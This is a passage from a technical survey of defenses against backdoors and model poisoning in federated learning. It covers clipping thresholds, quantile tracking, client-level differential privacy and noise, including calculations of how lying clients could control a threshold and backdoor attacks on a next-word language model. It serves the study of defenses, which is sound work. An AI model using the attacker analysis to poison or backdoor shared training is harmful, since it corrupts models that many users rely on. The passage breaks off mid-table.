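The median-based threshold and a well-chosen fixed threshold both stopped the two backdoors without slowing training, so the experiment doesn't show that a moving threshold protects better than the best fixed one. On CIFAR-10, the fixed threshold that worked was about three times the median honest norm. The advantage of the median-based threshold is that the same multiplier worked for both tasks, while the fixed thresholds that worked were 1 for one task and 5 for the other. An operator who doesn't know the attack in advance can start with a multiplier of 1.5 with some confidence, although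 Lycklama and colleagues still recommend tuning it along with the other training settings.

There was also a fair amount of room for error in setting the bound. Backdoor attacks did well when it was 15 times the median, while attacks meant to lower overall accuracy became effective only at about 30 times the median, after 500 rounds of attack.

Both models were already pre-trained, with 88% accuracy on the digits and 80% on CIFAR-10, so the experiment skipped the early rounds in which norms may change most. The threshold varied by a factor of 3.6 on the digits and only 1.4 on CIFAR-10, and a fixed threshold would probably look worse over a full training run. Both backdoors targeted common kinds of input, and Lycklama and colleagues found that the same median-based rule did not stop a persistent attacker who targeted rare ones.

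### Tracking a quantile with one bit per client

The median rule requires the server to collect a norm from each client. Andrew and colleagues showed how to track the median, or any other quantile, using a single bit from each client. The operator picks a target quantile $\gamma$, such as 0.5 for the median or 0.9 for the 90th percentile, and the server looks for a threshold $C$ such that a fraction $\gamma$ of the updates have norms at or below $C$.

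At the start of a round, the server sends out the current threshold with the model. Each client trains, compares the norm of its update with $C$, and reports a 1 if the norm is at most $C$ and a 0 if it is larger. It then clips the update and sends it along with the bit. The server averages the bits to get $b$, the share of updates that did not need clipping, and sets the threshold for the next round:

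$$C \leftarrow C \cdot \exp\bigl(-0.2\,(b - \gamma)\bigr)$$

If too few updates fit under the threshold, $b$ is less than $\gamma$, so the exponent is positive and the threshold rises. If too many fit, it falls. The constant 0.2 sets how fast the threshold changes.

The rule comes from a standard way of defining a quantile as the solution to a minimization problem. For a norm $X$, let

$$\ell_\gamma(C; X) = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)(C - X) & \text{if } X \le C \\ \gamma\,(X - C) & \text{if } X > C \end{cases}$$

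As $C$ rises, this loss increases at the rate $1-\gamma$ for each norm under the threshold and decreases at the rate $\gamma$ for each norm above it. The average slope is therefore $b - \gamma$, where $b$ is the share of norms under the threshold, and it is zero when $b = \gamma$. Ordinary gradient descent would subtract a multiple of $b - \gamma$ from $C$. Andrew and colleagues instead multiply $C$ by a factor, because subtracting with a fixed step size is too slow when the threshold should be 100 and can make it negative when it should be 0.01.

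Suppose five clients have norms that stay at 0.5, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4, and the server tracks the median from a starting threshold of 0.4.

| Round | Threshold | Share that fits ($b$) | Multiplier | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0 | 1.105 | 0.442 |
| 2 | 0.442 | 0 | 1.105 | 0.489 |
| 3 | 0.489 | 0 | 1.105 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.2 | 1.062 | 0.573 |
| 13 | 0.927 | 0.4 | 1.020 | 0.945 |
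| 30 | 1.302 | 0.6 | 0.980 | 1.276 |
| 31 | 1.276 | 0.4 | 1.020 | 1.302 |

The threshold climbs by 10.5% per round while it is below every norm, slows down as it approaches the median, and then alternates between 1.276 and 1.302, just below and just above the true median of 1.3. Andrew and colleagues start at 0.1 on all six tasks. They advise starting low because the threshold takes only about 25 rounds to grow tenfold, whereas a high start adds a lot of noise in the first rounds. A low start also helps with defense, because a high one gives an attacker several rounds with almost no limit.

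The bits reveal something about the clients' data, so the server adds noise to their sum. With 100 clients per round, the recommended noise has a standard deviation of 5. The error in $b$ is then below 0.1 in about 95% of rounds, and an error that small changes the threshold by at most 2%. To keep the overall privacy guarantee the same, the noise on the updates has to increase by only 0.5%. The method also suits secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of the bits.

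A high target quantile makes the threshold slow to fall. When every update's norm is within the threshold, a server that tracks the median lowers the threshold by 9.5% per round and can halve it in 7 rounds. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the threshold falls by at most 2% per round, and halving it takes 35 rounds. If honest norms shrink faster than that, the threshold becomes looser relative to them for a while, much as a fixed threshold would.

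### Is the median too tight?

Lycklama and colleagues chose a multiplier of 1.5 because they believe a threshold at the median would discard half of the updates and slow training drastically. Andrew and colleagues recommend the median as the default threshold. On five of their six tasks, it did about as well as the best fixed threshold they could find afterwards. For example, both thresholds gave 55.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while on handwritten characters the median gave 85.0% and the fixed threshold 84.8%.

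Clipping shortens the longer half of the updates but does not remove them, so "discard" overstates the effect. Suppose five updates have the norms from the example and all point in the same direction.

| Threshold | Average length after clipping | Threshold divided by average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | no limit |
| 1.95 (1.5 times the median) | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 1.3 (the median) | 1.06 | 1.23 |

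Clipping at the median shortens the average step by 21%, which slows training if nothing else changes. The server can compensate by raising its learning rate by about 26%. Andrew and colleagues retuned the server learning rate for every threshold, fixed or adaptive, by trying five values from 1 to 10 times the original and reporting the best. Lycklama and colleagues describe one server setting for each task. The digit model moved by the full average update, and the CIFAR-10 model moved by 40% of it.

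Another difference is that Lycklama and colleagues were concerned with how quickly the model converged, while Andrew and colleagues compared models after 1,200 to 4,000 rounds, when a slower start may no longer matter. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the operator adjusts the server learning rate and how long training lasts. If the rate is adjusted and training is long enough, the median is not too tight a threshold for ordinary accuracy on most of these tasks.

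On the sixth task, predicting Stack Overflow tags, clipping at the median scored 51.5 and the best fixed threshold scored 56.1. The best fixed threshold was 16, the lowest one tested, so the median was too loose on this task, and the result doesn't support the worry that the median is too tight. The runs included noise proportional to the threshold, which may partly explain why a low threshold did so well.

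Raising the server learning rate also multiplies the attacker's contribution, and Andrew and colleagues had no attackers in their experiments. The last column of the table gives the length of the attacker's longest update relative to the average honest one, a ratio that the server learning rate doesn't affect. At the median, the attacker can have 1.23 times the influence of an average client, compared with 1.56 times at the looser threshold, which suggests that the median is still the better defense.

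A stronger argument against the median is that clipping there can remove the influence of clients with unusual data. Shulgin and Richtárik prove that their convergence bound for clipping at a fixed quantile contains an error that no choice of step size removes, and they give an example in which clipping at the median misses the best model. Suppose a model has one parameter, three clients have data favoring 0, two have data favoring 10, and each update goes a tenth of the way toward the client's preferred value. The best compromise under squared error is 4. At 4, three clients send −0.4 and two send +0.6. The median norm is 0.4, so the server shortens the +0.6 updates to +0.4, and the average becomes −0.08. The average is also negative at every value between 0 and 4, so the model ends up at 0, as if the two minority clients had not taken part.

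*Fedward* (2023) makes a related criticism of FLAME, that clipping at the median removes most of the critical information in honest clients' updates when there are few attackers. Shulgin and Richtárik propose raising the quantile toward 1 during training while reducing the step size. That might suit a server that clips for privacy, but it would loosen the limit on attackers' updates in the late rounds, when a backdoor is easiest to plant. A threshold modestly above the median, such as 1.5 times the median, seems a more reasonable compromise when clients' data differ a lot.

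### What lying clients can do to the threshold

If the threshold depends on what clients report, malicious clients can lie about it. The effect on quantile tracking is simple to calculate. Suppose that a share $a$ of the sampled clients always reports a norm above the threshold, whatever they actually send. Let $F(C)$ be the share of honest clients whose norms are at most $C$. The average bit is then $(1-a)F(C)$, and the threshold stops moving when this equals $\gamma$, that is, when

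$$F(C) = \frac{\gamma}{1-a}$$

The liars can also report that their norms are always below the threshold. The average bit is then $a + (1-a)F(C)$, and the threshold settles where

$$F(C) = \frac{\gamma - a}{1-a}$$

The table shows the resulting percentile of honest norms. These figures are calculations and not experimental results.

| Target quantile | Share of liars | All report large norms | All report small norms |
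|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 71.4 | 28.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | control lost | control lost |
| 0.9 | 5% | 94.7 | 89.5 |
| 0.9 | 10% | control lost | 88.9 |

When the threshold is set at the median norm, 10% of clients can raise it only from the 50th to the 56th percentile of honest norms by lying about their own. If honest norms are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the threshold rises from 1.00 to 1.11, so each attacker can send an update 11% longer than before. At the 90th percentile, the same 10% can control the threshold. It can then settle anywhere above the largest honest norm, and if more clients lie, it grows without limit. With 20% lying, it grows by 2% per round and reaches ten times its starting value after about 115 rounds.

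Malicious clients that understate their norms control the threshold once their share of clients reaches the target quantile $\gamma$. Above that share, the threshold shrinks toward zero and training stops. An attacker who wants a backdoor has little reason to do this, since the threshold also limits the malicious updates, but it would work for an attacker who wants to sabotage training. A high target quantile is therefore vulnerable to inflated reports and a low one to understated reports, and the median gives the best protection against both at once. This is a reason to prefer the median regardless of accuracy. An operator who wants a looser threshold can multiply the median by a constant, as Lycklama and colleagues do, and an attacker would still need 50% of the clients to control it.

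An operator who prefers to track a high quantile can allow for lying clients in advance by lowering the target quantile. If up to 10% of clients lie, a target of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ keeps the threshold at or below the honest clients' 90th percentile.

The first formula also holds approximately for the per-round median used by Geyer and colleagues and by FLAME, since adding very large values moves the median up through the honest ones in the same way. The rules differ when a round happens to select more malicious clients than honest ones. Li and colleagues avoided such rounds in their experiments by having every client take part in every round. With random selection, if 40% of a large population is malicious, they occur in about one in ten samples of 30. The attackers can then set a per-round median as high as they like and send updates of that length. A tracked median can rise by at most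 10.5% in one round, even if every client lies, and the new value applies only from the next round.

No published experiment seems to have tested malicious clients that misreport the bit in the algorithm of Andrew and colleagues. Merad and Gaïffas (2023) studied a related setting in *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*. A single learner receives a stream of gradients, of which a share $\eta$ can be arbitrary, and clips each one to a quantile of the uncorrupted norms. Their convergence theorem allows only quantiles between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, because the learner cannot estimate the others from corrupted data. The calculation gives the same limits when $\eta$ is the share of clients that misreport.

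Lycklama and colleagues came close to a federated test by combining a median-based threshold with large shares of malicious clients, including 26.7% per round in the digit task and 50% on CIFAR-10. But in the attack they describe, the malicious clients split a boosted update among themselves and send no false reports. By the formula, 26.7% of clients could move the median to the 68th percentile of honest norms by lying, and 50% could control it, so the attackers in those experiments may have done less damage than they could have.

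Malicious clients pose little threat to the threshold when the clients are phones, because the median barely moves if 0.01% of them are malicious. Tracking the 90th percentile is risky in a consortium of 30 banks, where each bank is 3.3% of the total, because three colluding banks would be enough to control the threshold.

### Adaptive robust clipping

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, build the expected number of attackers into the rule. If the server wants to tolerate up to $f$ malicious participants out of $n$, it clips the

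$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor$$

longest vectors to the norm of the next longest. With 30 participants and $f = 3$, $k$ is 5, so the server shortens the five longest vectors to the length of the sixth. If it expects no attackers, it clips nothing.

As long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious, $k$ is at least $f$, so the $k+1$ longest vectors include at least one honest one and the threshold cannot exceed the largest honest norm. In the example with 27 honest participants, three attackers can raise the threshold to the third-largest honest norm by sending enormous vectors, or lower it to the sixth-largest by sending zeros. They cannot move it outside this range, provided that there are no more than three of them.

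Allouah and colleagues use this rule, called adaptive robust clipping, before a *robust aggregator*, a replacement for the average such as one that drops the most extreme values of each parameter. Their definition of robustness requires the result to be close to the honest average whenever the honest vectors are close together. They prove that clipping to any fixed threshold before aggregating breaks this guarantee. For example, if every honest participant sends the number 10 and the threshold is 3, the result is at most 3 even though the honest vectors agree perfectly. The adaptive rule would set the threshold to 10. In general it keeps the guarantee, though the bound on the error can be up to three times as large.

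The results were much better than this weaker bound suggests. In one experiment, 16 honest participants and one attacker trained on CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data. Allouah and colleagues ran five attacks and recorded the lowest accuracy. Four robust aggregators scored between 41% and 52% without clipping and between 67% and 69% with it, compared with 76.5% in a run without an attacker. Clipping helped most when participants' data differed strongly, and made little difference when the data were similar and there were few attackers.

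These results support adding clipping to a robust aggregator, but they don't measure how well clipping protects a plain average. The method also suits federations of organizations better than federations of phones, because the server has to compare the norms of all participants and needs a reliable upper limit on the number of attackers.

### Adaptive clipping for language models

In newer work on fine-tuning language models, the threshold responds to the model's progress instead of the clients' norms. Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DP-LAC*, have the server evaluate the model after each round on its own validation data. If $v_{t-1}$ and $v_{t-2}$ are the losses (the errors that training tries to reduce) after the previous two rounds, the new threshold is

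$$C_t = C_{t-1} \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{v_{t-1}}{v_{t-2}}\right)$$

The threshold falls by the same percentage as the loss, on the assumption that updates get shorter as the model improves. The rule never raises the threshold. If the loss goes from 0.6 to 0.5, back to 0.6 and down to 0.5 again, a threshold of 8 falls to 6.7, stays there and then falls to 5.6, even though the second fall only returns the loss to 0.5. Uneven progress could make the threshold too low.

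The threshold never rises, so its starting value matters a lot. In the first round, each client tries several thresholds on its own update, adds simulated noise, and checks which result has a loss closest to its unclipped model's. It reports the nearest match from a public list of 27 values between 0.1 and 80. The server adds noise to the counts and starts with the value that has the highest count.

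Mehmood and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients fine-tuning TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters, for 200 rounds. In classifying the sentiment of sentences, at the middle of three privacy levels, their rule reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for a fixed threshold and 62.1% for Andrew and colleagues' quantile tracking. All three started at a threshold of 8. When Mehmood and colleagues also counted the privacy that tuning each method's settings would use up, and let their own method choose its starting threshold, their rule reached 78.1%, the fixed threshold 66.8% and quantile tracking 55.3%.

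The comparison puts quantile tracking at a disadvantage. Andrew and colleagues advise a low starting value and used 0.1, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest that their untuned starting value explains the poor result. Andrew and colleagues also recommend tuning on public data, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The experiment therefore shows that the new rule works well without tuning, but not that quantile tracking fails on language models when the operator follows Andrew and colleagues' advice.

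DP-LAC is a privacy method, and its experiments include no malicious clients. Its clear strength as a defense would be that, after the first round, the threshold depends only on a loss that the server measures itself, so clients can affect it only by changing the model. The first round is less secure because clients vote on the threshold. If the most popular value gets votes from 20% of honest clients, attackers who make up just over one-sixth of the sample can outvote them and choose the largest value on the list. The threshold would then fall only as fast as the loss, which might take most of the training run.

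## Gaussian noise for privacy and smaller noise for defense alone

Clipping limits how far one client can move the model, but the client's contribution is still in the average, so someone who studies the resulting models may be able to work out what the client's data contained. Researchers first combined clipping with noise for privacy, because random noise can hide a contribution whose maximum size is known. Later work used the combination against malicious clients, with less noise.

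### Privacy for whole clients

Differential privacy compares two training runs that differ only in whether one party's data are present. In *client-level differential privacy*, that party is a client with its entire dataset. Let $d$ and $d'$ be two collections of training data, where adding or removing all the examples of one client turns one into the other. A randomized training procedure $A$ satisfies the guarantee with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every such pair and every set $R$ of possible trained models,

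$$\Pr[A(d) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(d') \in R] + \delta$$

The inequality holds in both directions because $d$ and $d'$ are interchangeable. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one client's data can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. With $\varepsilon = 1.97$, it can make an outcome up to 7.2 times as likely. If a model had a 0.1% chance of learning to complete a phrase with a particular password, one more client's data could then raise that chance to at most 0.72%. The term $\delta$ adds a small probability to these bounds, and experimenters usually set it well below one over the number of clients.

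Most earlier work on private machine learning protected single training examples. McMahan and colleagues considered this too weak for a phone keyboard, because one person contributes thousands of words and may type the same sensitive phrase many times. A guarantee for one example extends to a group, but $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the size of the group. In their experiments each client has 1,600 words, so if each word counts as an example, a strong guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per word becomes $\varepsilon = 16$ per client, which allows a probability ratio of almost nine million.

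The guarantee holds against anyone who sees the trained model, whatever else they know, but not against the server, which receives the updates before it adds the noise. Clients can avoid trusting the server by adding noise themselves, which is called *local* differential privacy, but then each client needs enough noise to hide its own update. With 1,250 clients, the average would contain about 35 times as much noise as when the server adds it once.

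### The steps of DP-FedAvg

DP-FedAvg is McMahan and colleagues' private version of federated averaging. Before training, the server gives client $k$, which has $n_k$ examples, the weight $p_k = \min(n_k/\hat{n}, 1)$, where $\hat{n}$ is a cap on the number of examples that count. With a cap of 100, a client with 50 examples has a weight of 0.5, and every client with 100 or more has a weight of 1. The cap also limits what a malicious client gains by overstating its dataset size. Let $P$ be the total weight of all clients in the population, including those not taking part in a given round.

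**Sampling.** In each round, the server selects each client independently with probability $q$, so the number of participants varies. The privacy calculation depends on this independent selection. McMahan and colleagues trained on posts by 763,430 Reddit users. With $q = 100/763{,}430$, a round has 100 participants on average and usually between 80 and 120.

Each selected client trains on its own data in small batches. After each batch, if its copy of the model is farther than the threshold $S$ from the global model, the client pulls the copy back to distance $S$, so the update it sends is already clipped. Clients also clip their updates before sending them in *Differential Privacy in TFF*, TensorFlow's tutorial for a widely used federated learning library.

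Client-side clipping is acceptable for privacy, because a client that skips it weakens only the guarantee for its own data. To defend against model poisoning as well, the server has to clip the updates again when it receives them or verify their norms.

**Averaging.** The server adds up the weighted updates and divides by the total weight it *expects* in a round, not by the weight of the clients that actually took part:

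$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} p_k \Delta_k}{qP}$$

If the server expects 100 clients of equal weight and gets 90, it still divides by 100, so the result is 10% shorter than the true average. In return, the sensitivity is easy to bound. Adding one client changes the numerator by a vector of length at most $S$ and leaves the denominator alone, so the result changes by at most

$$\frac{S}{qP}$$

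If the server divided by the actual weight, a new client would change both the numerator and the denominator. McMahan and colleagues prove a bound of $2S/(qP_{\min})$ for that version, where $P_{\min}$ keeps the denominator from getting too small. This bound is at least twice the one for the fixed denominator, so it requires at least twice as much noise. The two versions converged equally fast on the Reddit data, so McMahan and colleagues kept the fixed denominator.

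**Noise.** The server draws an independent Gaussian random number for each parameter, with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\sigma = z\,\frac{S}{qP}$$

and adds these numbers to the average before it updates the model. The factor $z$ is the noise multiplier. TensorFlow describes an equivalent procedure in which the server adds noise to the sum of the updates and then divides. If the sum of 1,250 updates gets noise with a standard deviation of 15, the average has noise of 0.012.

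### Counting the privacy loss over many rounds

Each round reveals a little more about the clients, so the server has to track the total privacy loss. DP-FedAvg does this with the *moments accountant*, which gives a much tighter bound than simply adding up the $\varepsilon$ of every round. For any result of a round, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with a client's data and its probability without them. Because the noise is random, so is the loss, and the accountant bounds its moments, which are averages that describe how often large losses occur. Each round uses fresh noise, so these bounds can be added across rounds. The total is then converted into the smallest $\varepsilon$ that the method can guarantee for the chosen $\delta$.

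Random sampling makes this total much smaller, because a client has no direct influence on rounds it isn't selected for, and an observer doesn't know which rounds included it. McMahan and colleagues calculated the following values, with $\delta$ set slightly below one over the number of clients.

| Clients in total | Expected per round | Noise multiplier | $\varepsilon$ after 1 round | After 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
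|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 7.50 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 8.13 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 187 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 1.95 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

In the second row, simple addition would give an $\varepsilon$ of 1,170 after 1,000 rounds instead of 1.28. The benefit depends on the server choosing a small share of a large population. The total rises much faster when the server samples 1% of the clients per round, as in the third row, than when it samples 0.1%. A consortium of 30 banks gets no benefit from sampling, because every bank takes part in every round.

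Privacy loss also grows with the number of training rounds. With 5,000 expected clients per round and a noise multiplier of 1, $\varepsilon$ is 3.81 after 3,000 rounds and 8.92 after 20,000. McMahan and colleagues compared DP-FedAvg with a version in which each client computes only one gradient per round, and that version needed many more rounds to reach the same accuracy. Letting clients take many training steps per round therefore reduces both privacy loss and communication.

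### The same privacy with 100 clients and with 1,250

The noise multiplier determines the privacy guarantee, but the model's accuracy depends on $\sigma$, the amount of noise added to each parameter. For a given noise multiplier, $\sigma$ depends on the number of clients per round. McMahan and colleagues work through two cases for their language model.

| | 100 clients | 1,250 clients |
|---|---|---|
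| Threshold | 20 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 20/100 = 0.2 | 15/1,250 = 0.012 |
| Noise for a multiplier of 1 | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| Effect on the model | destroys its accuracy | small loss late in training |

With 1,250 clients per round, training satisfies client-level differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1.97$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$ after 3,000 rounds. Each client takes part in about five of those rounds on average. The noise is lower mostly because each round has more clients, and only slightly because the threshold is lower. At a threshold of 15, a round with 100 clients would still need noise of 0.15.

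Training with 1,250 clients per round takes far more computation, so McMahan and colleagues looked for a less demanding way to find out how much noise the model could tolerate. They trained it twice with a threshold of 15 and noise of 0.012, once with 100 clients per round and once with 1,250. The accuracy curves were almost identical, so researchers can test a noise level with few clients and then calculate how many the privacy guarantee requires. TensorFlow also recommends starting this way.

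The two models had the same threshold, the same noise and nearly the same accuracy, but very different privacy. With 100 clients, the sensitivity is 0.15 and the noise multiplier is only 0.08, which gives a guarantee that McMahan and colleagues call vacuous. We therefore can't tell from $\sigma$ alone whether a system is private.

### Weak differential privacy

The run with 100 clients had clipping and noise but no meaningful privacy. Sun and colleagues proposed using this combination deliberately as a defense and called it *weak differential privacy*. They reasoned that private training requires relatively large amounts of noise and that a smaller amount might be enough to disrupt a backdoor. The procedure is the same as in DP-FedAvg, but the operator chooses the noise by its effect on attacks and ordinary accuracy rather than to reach a particular $\varepsilon$.

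They tested this on their handwritten digits with a clipping threshold of 5, which had not stopped the backdoor by itself. Adding noise to every parameter made the attack less successful and reduced overall performance only a little. They tried one noise level and gave no rule for choosing it.

The size of that noise is uncertain because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance, while its figure gives 0.025 as the standard deviation, $\sigma$. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of 0.158, about six times as large. With 30 equally weighted clients per round, the sensitivity is 5/30, or 0.167.

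| | If 0.025 is the standard deviation | If 0.025 is the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.025 | 0.158 |
| Noise multiplier | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Norm of the noise in a model with 100,000 parameters | 7.9 | 50 |

If 0.025 is the variance, the noise was not weak. The server selected 30 of 3,383 clients per round, just under 1%. For a sampling rate of 1% and a multiplier of 1, McMahan and colleagues calculated an $\varepsilon$ of about 3 after 1,000 rounds. Those settings are close enough to the digit experiment's to suggest that it would have had a real privacy guarantee, provided the server sampled clients independently. But Sun and colleagues say they added only a small amount of noise and did not aim for privacy, so the figure's reading of 0.025 as the standard deviation seems more likely. Anyone reproducing the result should still try both values, which differ by a factor of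 more than six.

### How noise might disrupt a backdoor

A vector of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an expected squared norm of $d\sigma^2$, and when $d$ is large, its norm is almost always very close to

$$\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

The language model of McMahan and colleagues has 1.35 million parameters, so the total norm of Gaussian noise added to it is about 1,160 (the square root of 1.35 million) times the standard deviation per parameter. A standard deviation of 0.012 gives a norm of about 13.9, nearly the maximum allowed for a single client's update, and a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a norm of about 232.

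Nearly all of the noise in these totals points in directions unrelated to the attack, so a large total does not mean that the noise will overwhelm the attack. Along any single direction fixed in advance, including the attacker's, the noise has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$, however many parameters the model has.

| Clients per round | Threshold | Total norm of the noise | Noise along the attacker's direction | Most that one client can move the model |
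|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 232 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 15 | 13.9 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| 1,250 | 15 | 13.9 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The last two columns give another way to understand the noise multiplier, as the standard deviation of the noise along the attacker's direction divided by the most that one client can move the model. At a multiplier of 1, the two are equal, so an observer has trouble telling whether the client contributed. At 0.15, the likely value for the digit experiment, the attacker's largest push in one round is almost seven times the standard deviation of that noise.

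The noise also has a mean of zero, so it is as likely to move the model further toward the attacker's goal as away from it, and over many rounds its effects partly cancel. If an attacker pushes in the same direction for 100 rounds, the displacement grows a hundredfold, while the noise along that direction grows only tenfold. In the digit experiment, the noise was too small to cancel a persistent push. Leaving aside what honest clients undo, the attacker could contribute a displacement of 16.7 in 100 rounds, compared with noise of 0.25, or 1.6 if 0.025 was the variance rather than the standard deviation.

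If noise disrupts a backdoor, it probably does so mainly by changing the rest of the model. The model's output depends on many parameters, and random changes to all of them can disturb behavior learned from few examples. Honest clients repair the damage to ordinary behavior in the next round because their data cover it, but they may have no data that would repair the backdoor. This could explain why noise sometimes harms an attack more than the main task. The explanation fits an attacker who appears once better than the attacker in the digit experiment, who returned every round and could repair the backdoor too.

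Some evidence suggests that small amounts of noise don't selectively erase rare behavior. McMahan and colleagues suspected that noise would push their language model away from rare words and toward common ones, since rare words get fewer real updates. They counted how many of the model's top ten predictions were among the 10, 50 or 100 most common words. Noise made little difference until it was large enough to reduce the model's overall quality, and then the model favored common words about as much as other models of similar quality. They didn't test backdoors, but backdoors resemble rare words in that few clients' data support them.

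### Clipping mattered more than noise in word prediction

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise against their attack before Sun and colleagues proposed weak differential privacy. They used a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, with ten backdoors that each complete a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose. They used 1,000 clients in each round to match the private training of McMahan and colleagues. The attacker knew the clipping threshold, because the server sends it to every client, and scaled each malicious update to stay within it. The researchers measured backdoor accuracy after a single round of attack.

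The attack remained effective when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in the round, or 50 of the 1,000. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the clipping threshold in one series of runs, with the noise fixed at 0.01, and varied the noise in another, with the threshold fixed at 15. The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, which they attributed to the distance between the backdoored model and the global one. Half of the ten backdoors dropped out of the second series because they required updates with norms above 15. With noise of 0.1, backdoor accuracy was still 25%.

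Comparing the clients' combined update with the noise along its direction helps explain this result. If the server took a plain average and 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise, fifty clients with updates of length 15 can together move the model by $50 \times 15/1{,}000 = 0.75$, which is 7.5 times the noise along their direction. For a single client, the sensitivity is 0.015, so the noise multiplier would be 6.7, far more than McMahan and colleagues used. Noise that hides one client well can therefore leave much of the influence of 50 cooperating clients.

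Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that low clipping thresholds and high noise stop the attack only at levels that greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. The digit experiment had a more favorable result, at least partly because the attacks differed. In the digit test, one client in 30 was malicious, and honest clients had correctly labeled examples of the attacked digit. In the word test, 50 attackers acted together, and honest clients were unlikely to have the trigger sentences in their data.

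### FLAME's estimate of how much noise is enough

Nguyen and colleagues objected that Sun and colleagues had found their noise level by trial and error. A server in federated learning can't do that, because it normally has neither the clients' data nor any poisoned examples. FLAME therefore calculates the noise from the updates. After filtering and clipping, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

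$$\sigma = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where $S_t$ is the median norm of the round's updates, which is also the clipping threshold. The noise shrinks as honest updates get shorter, so it doesn't drown them out late in training. Attackers who inflate the median by sending long updates also inflate the noise.

The argument for the formula starts from differential privacy. If training gives nearly the same distribution of models with and without the poisoned data, Nguyen and colleagues reason, the result contains no backdoor. They first imagine adding noise to each of the $n$ local models. Averaging those models gives the same result as adding one combined noise to the global model, with variance

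$$\sigma_G^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the noise on model $i$. Each $\sigma_i$ is $\lambda$ times that model's sensitivity $\Delta_i$, which the server can't measure without the data. Nguyen and colleagues therefore replace $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum\Delta_i^2$ with $S_t^2$, and this gives the formula.

That replacement is very rough. If every model's sensitivity equals $S_t$, the exact expression is $S_t^2/n$, so with 100 clients the formula gives ten times as much noise as the derivation does. The error is on the safe side in this case, but the formula can't establish the smallest sufficient amount of noise. The link between a model's sensitivity and the length of its update is also partly a hypothesis. Nguyen and colleagues argue for it formally only for linear models, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and rely on experiments for neural networks.

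The formula adapts the noise to the size of the updates, but the operator still has to decide how much noise is enough by choosing $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which determine $\lambda$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\lambda$ is about 4.8, so each parameter would get noise nearly five times as large as the norm of the whole median update. That much noise would make the network useless. In one of their experiments, noise of 0.01 was enough, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1$ only if the median update had a norm of about 0.002. With a larger median norm, the implied $\varepsilon$ is higher and the privacy guarantee weaker.

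Nguyen and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of noise that reduced backdoor accuracy to zero, with and without the other parts of FLAME. Their experiment used a network that detects attacks on household devices from their internet traffic, and 40 of the 100 clients in each round were malicious.

| Noise ($\sigma$) | Noise only: backdoor / ordinary accuracy | After filtering | After filtering and clipping |
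|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone eliminated the backdoor only at a level that reduced ordinary accuracy by almost half. A noise level of 0.08 reduced accuracy by a third and still left a little of the backdoor. With filtering and clipping, the smallest noise level tested was enough to eliminate the backdoor, with no visible loss of accuracy. However, the comparison has no row for zero noise, so filtering and clipping alone might have removed the backdoor.

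Another of their tests has a similar limitation. Of the 200 clients, 80 were malicious, and each poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that its update would blend in with honest ones. Filtering alone left backdoor accuracy at 100%, and the complete defense reduced it to zero. Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise, but the complete defense also included clipping, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

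### Choosing noise on runs without an attack

An operator who doesn't know the attack can still measure how much noise the model tolerates. In *SoK*, a study of backdoors that several clients plant together, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) trained without attackers and looked for a noise level that lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point. They set the clipping threshold to the median norm of honest updates over 300 rounds without an attack. They fixed both values before running the attacks they report, so they didn't tune the defense to those attacks.

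The experiment had 100 clients, four of them malicious, and the server picked ten at random each round. During 200 rounds, the malicious clients trained on some images that had a pattern of four small bars and were all labeled as the same class. The table shows the runs in which every attacker used the complete pattern. The noise multipliers are calculated from the threshold and the ten clients per round, assuming that the server added the noise to the average.

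| | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.185 | 0.425 | 4.79 |
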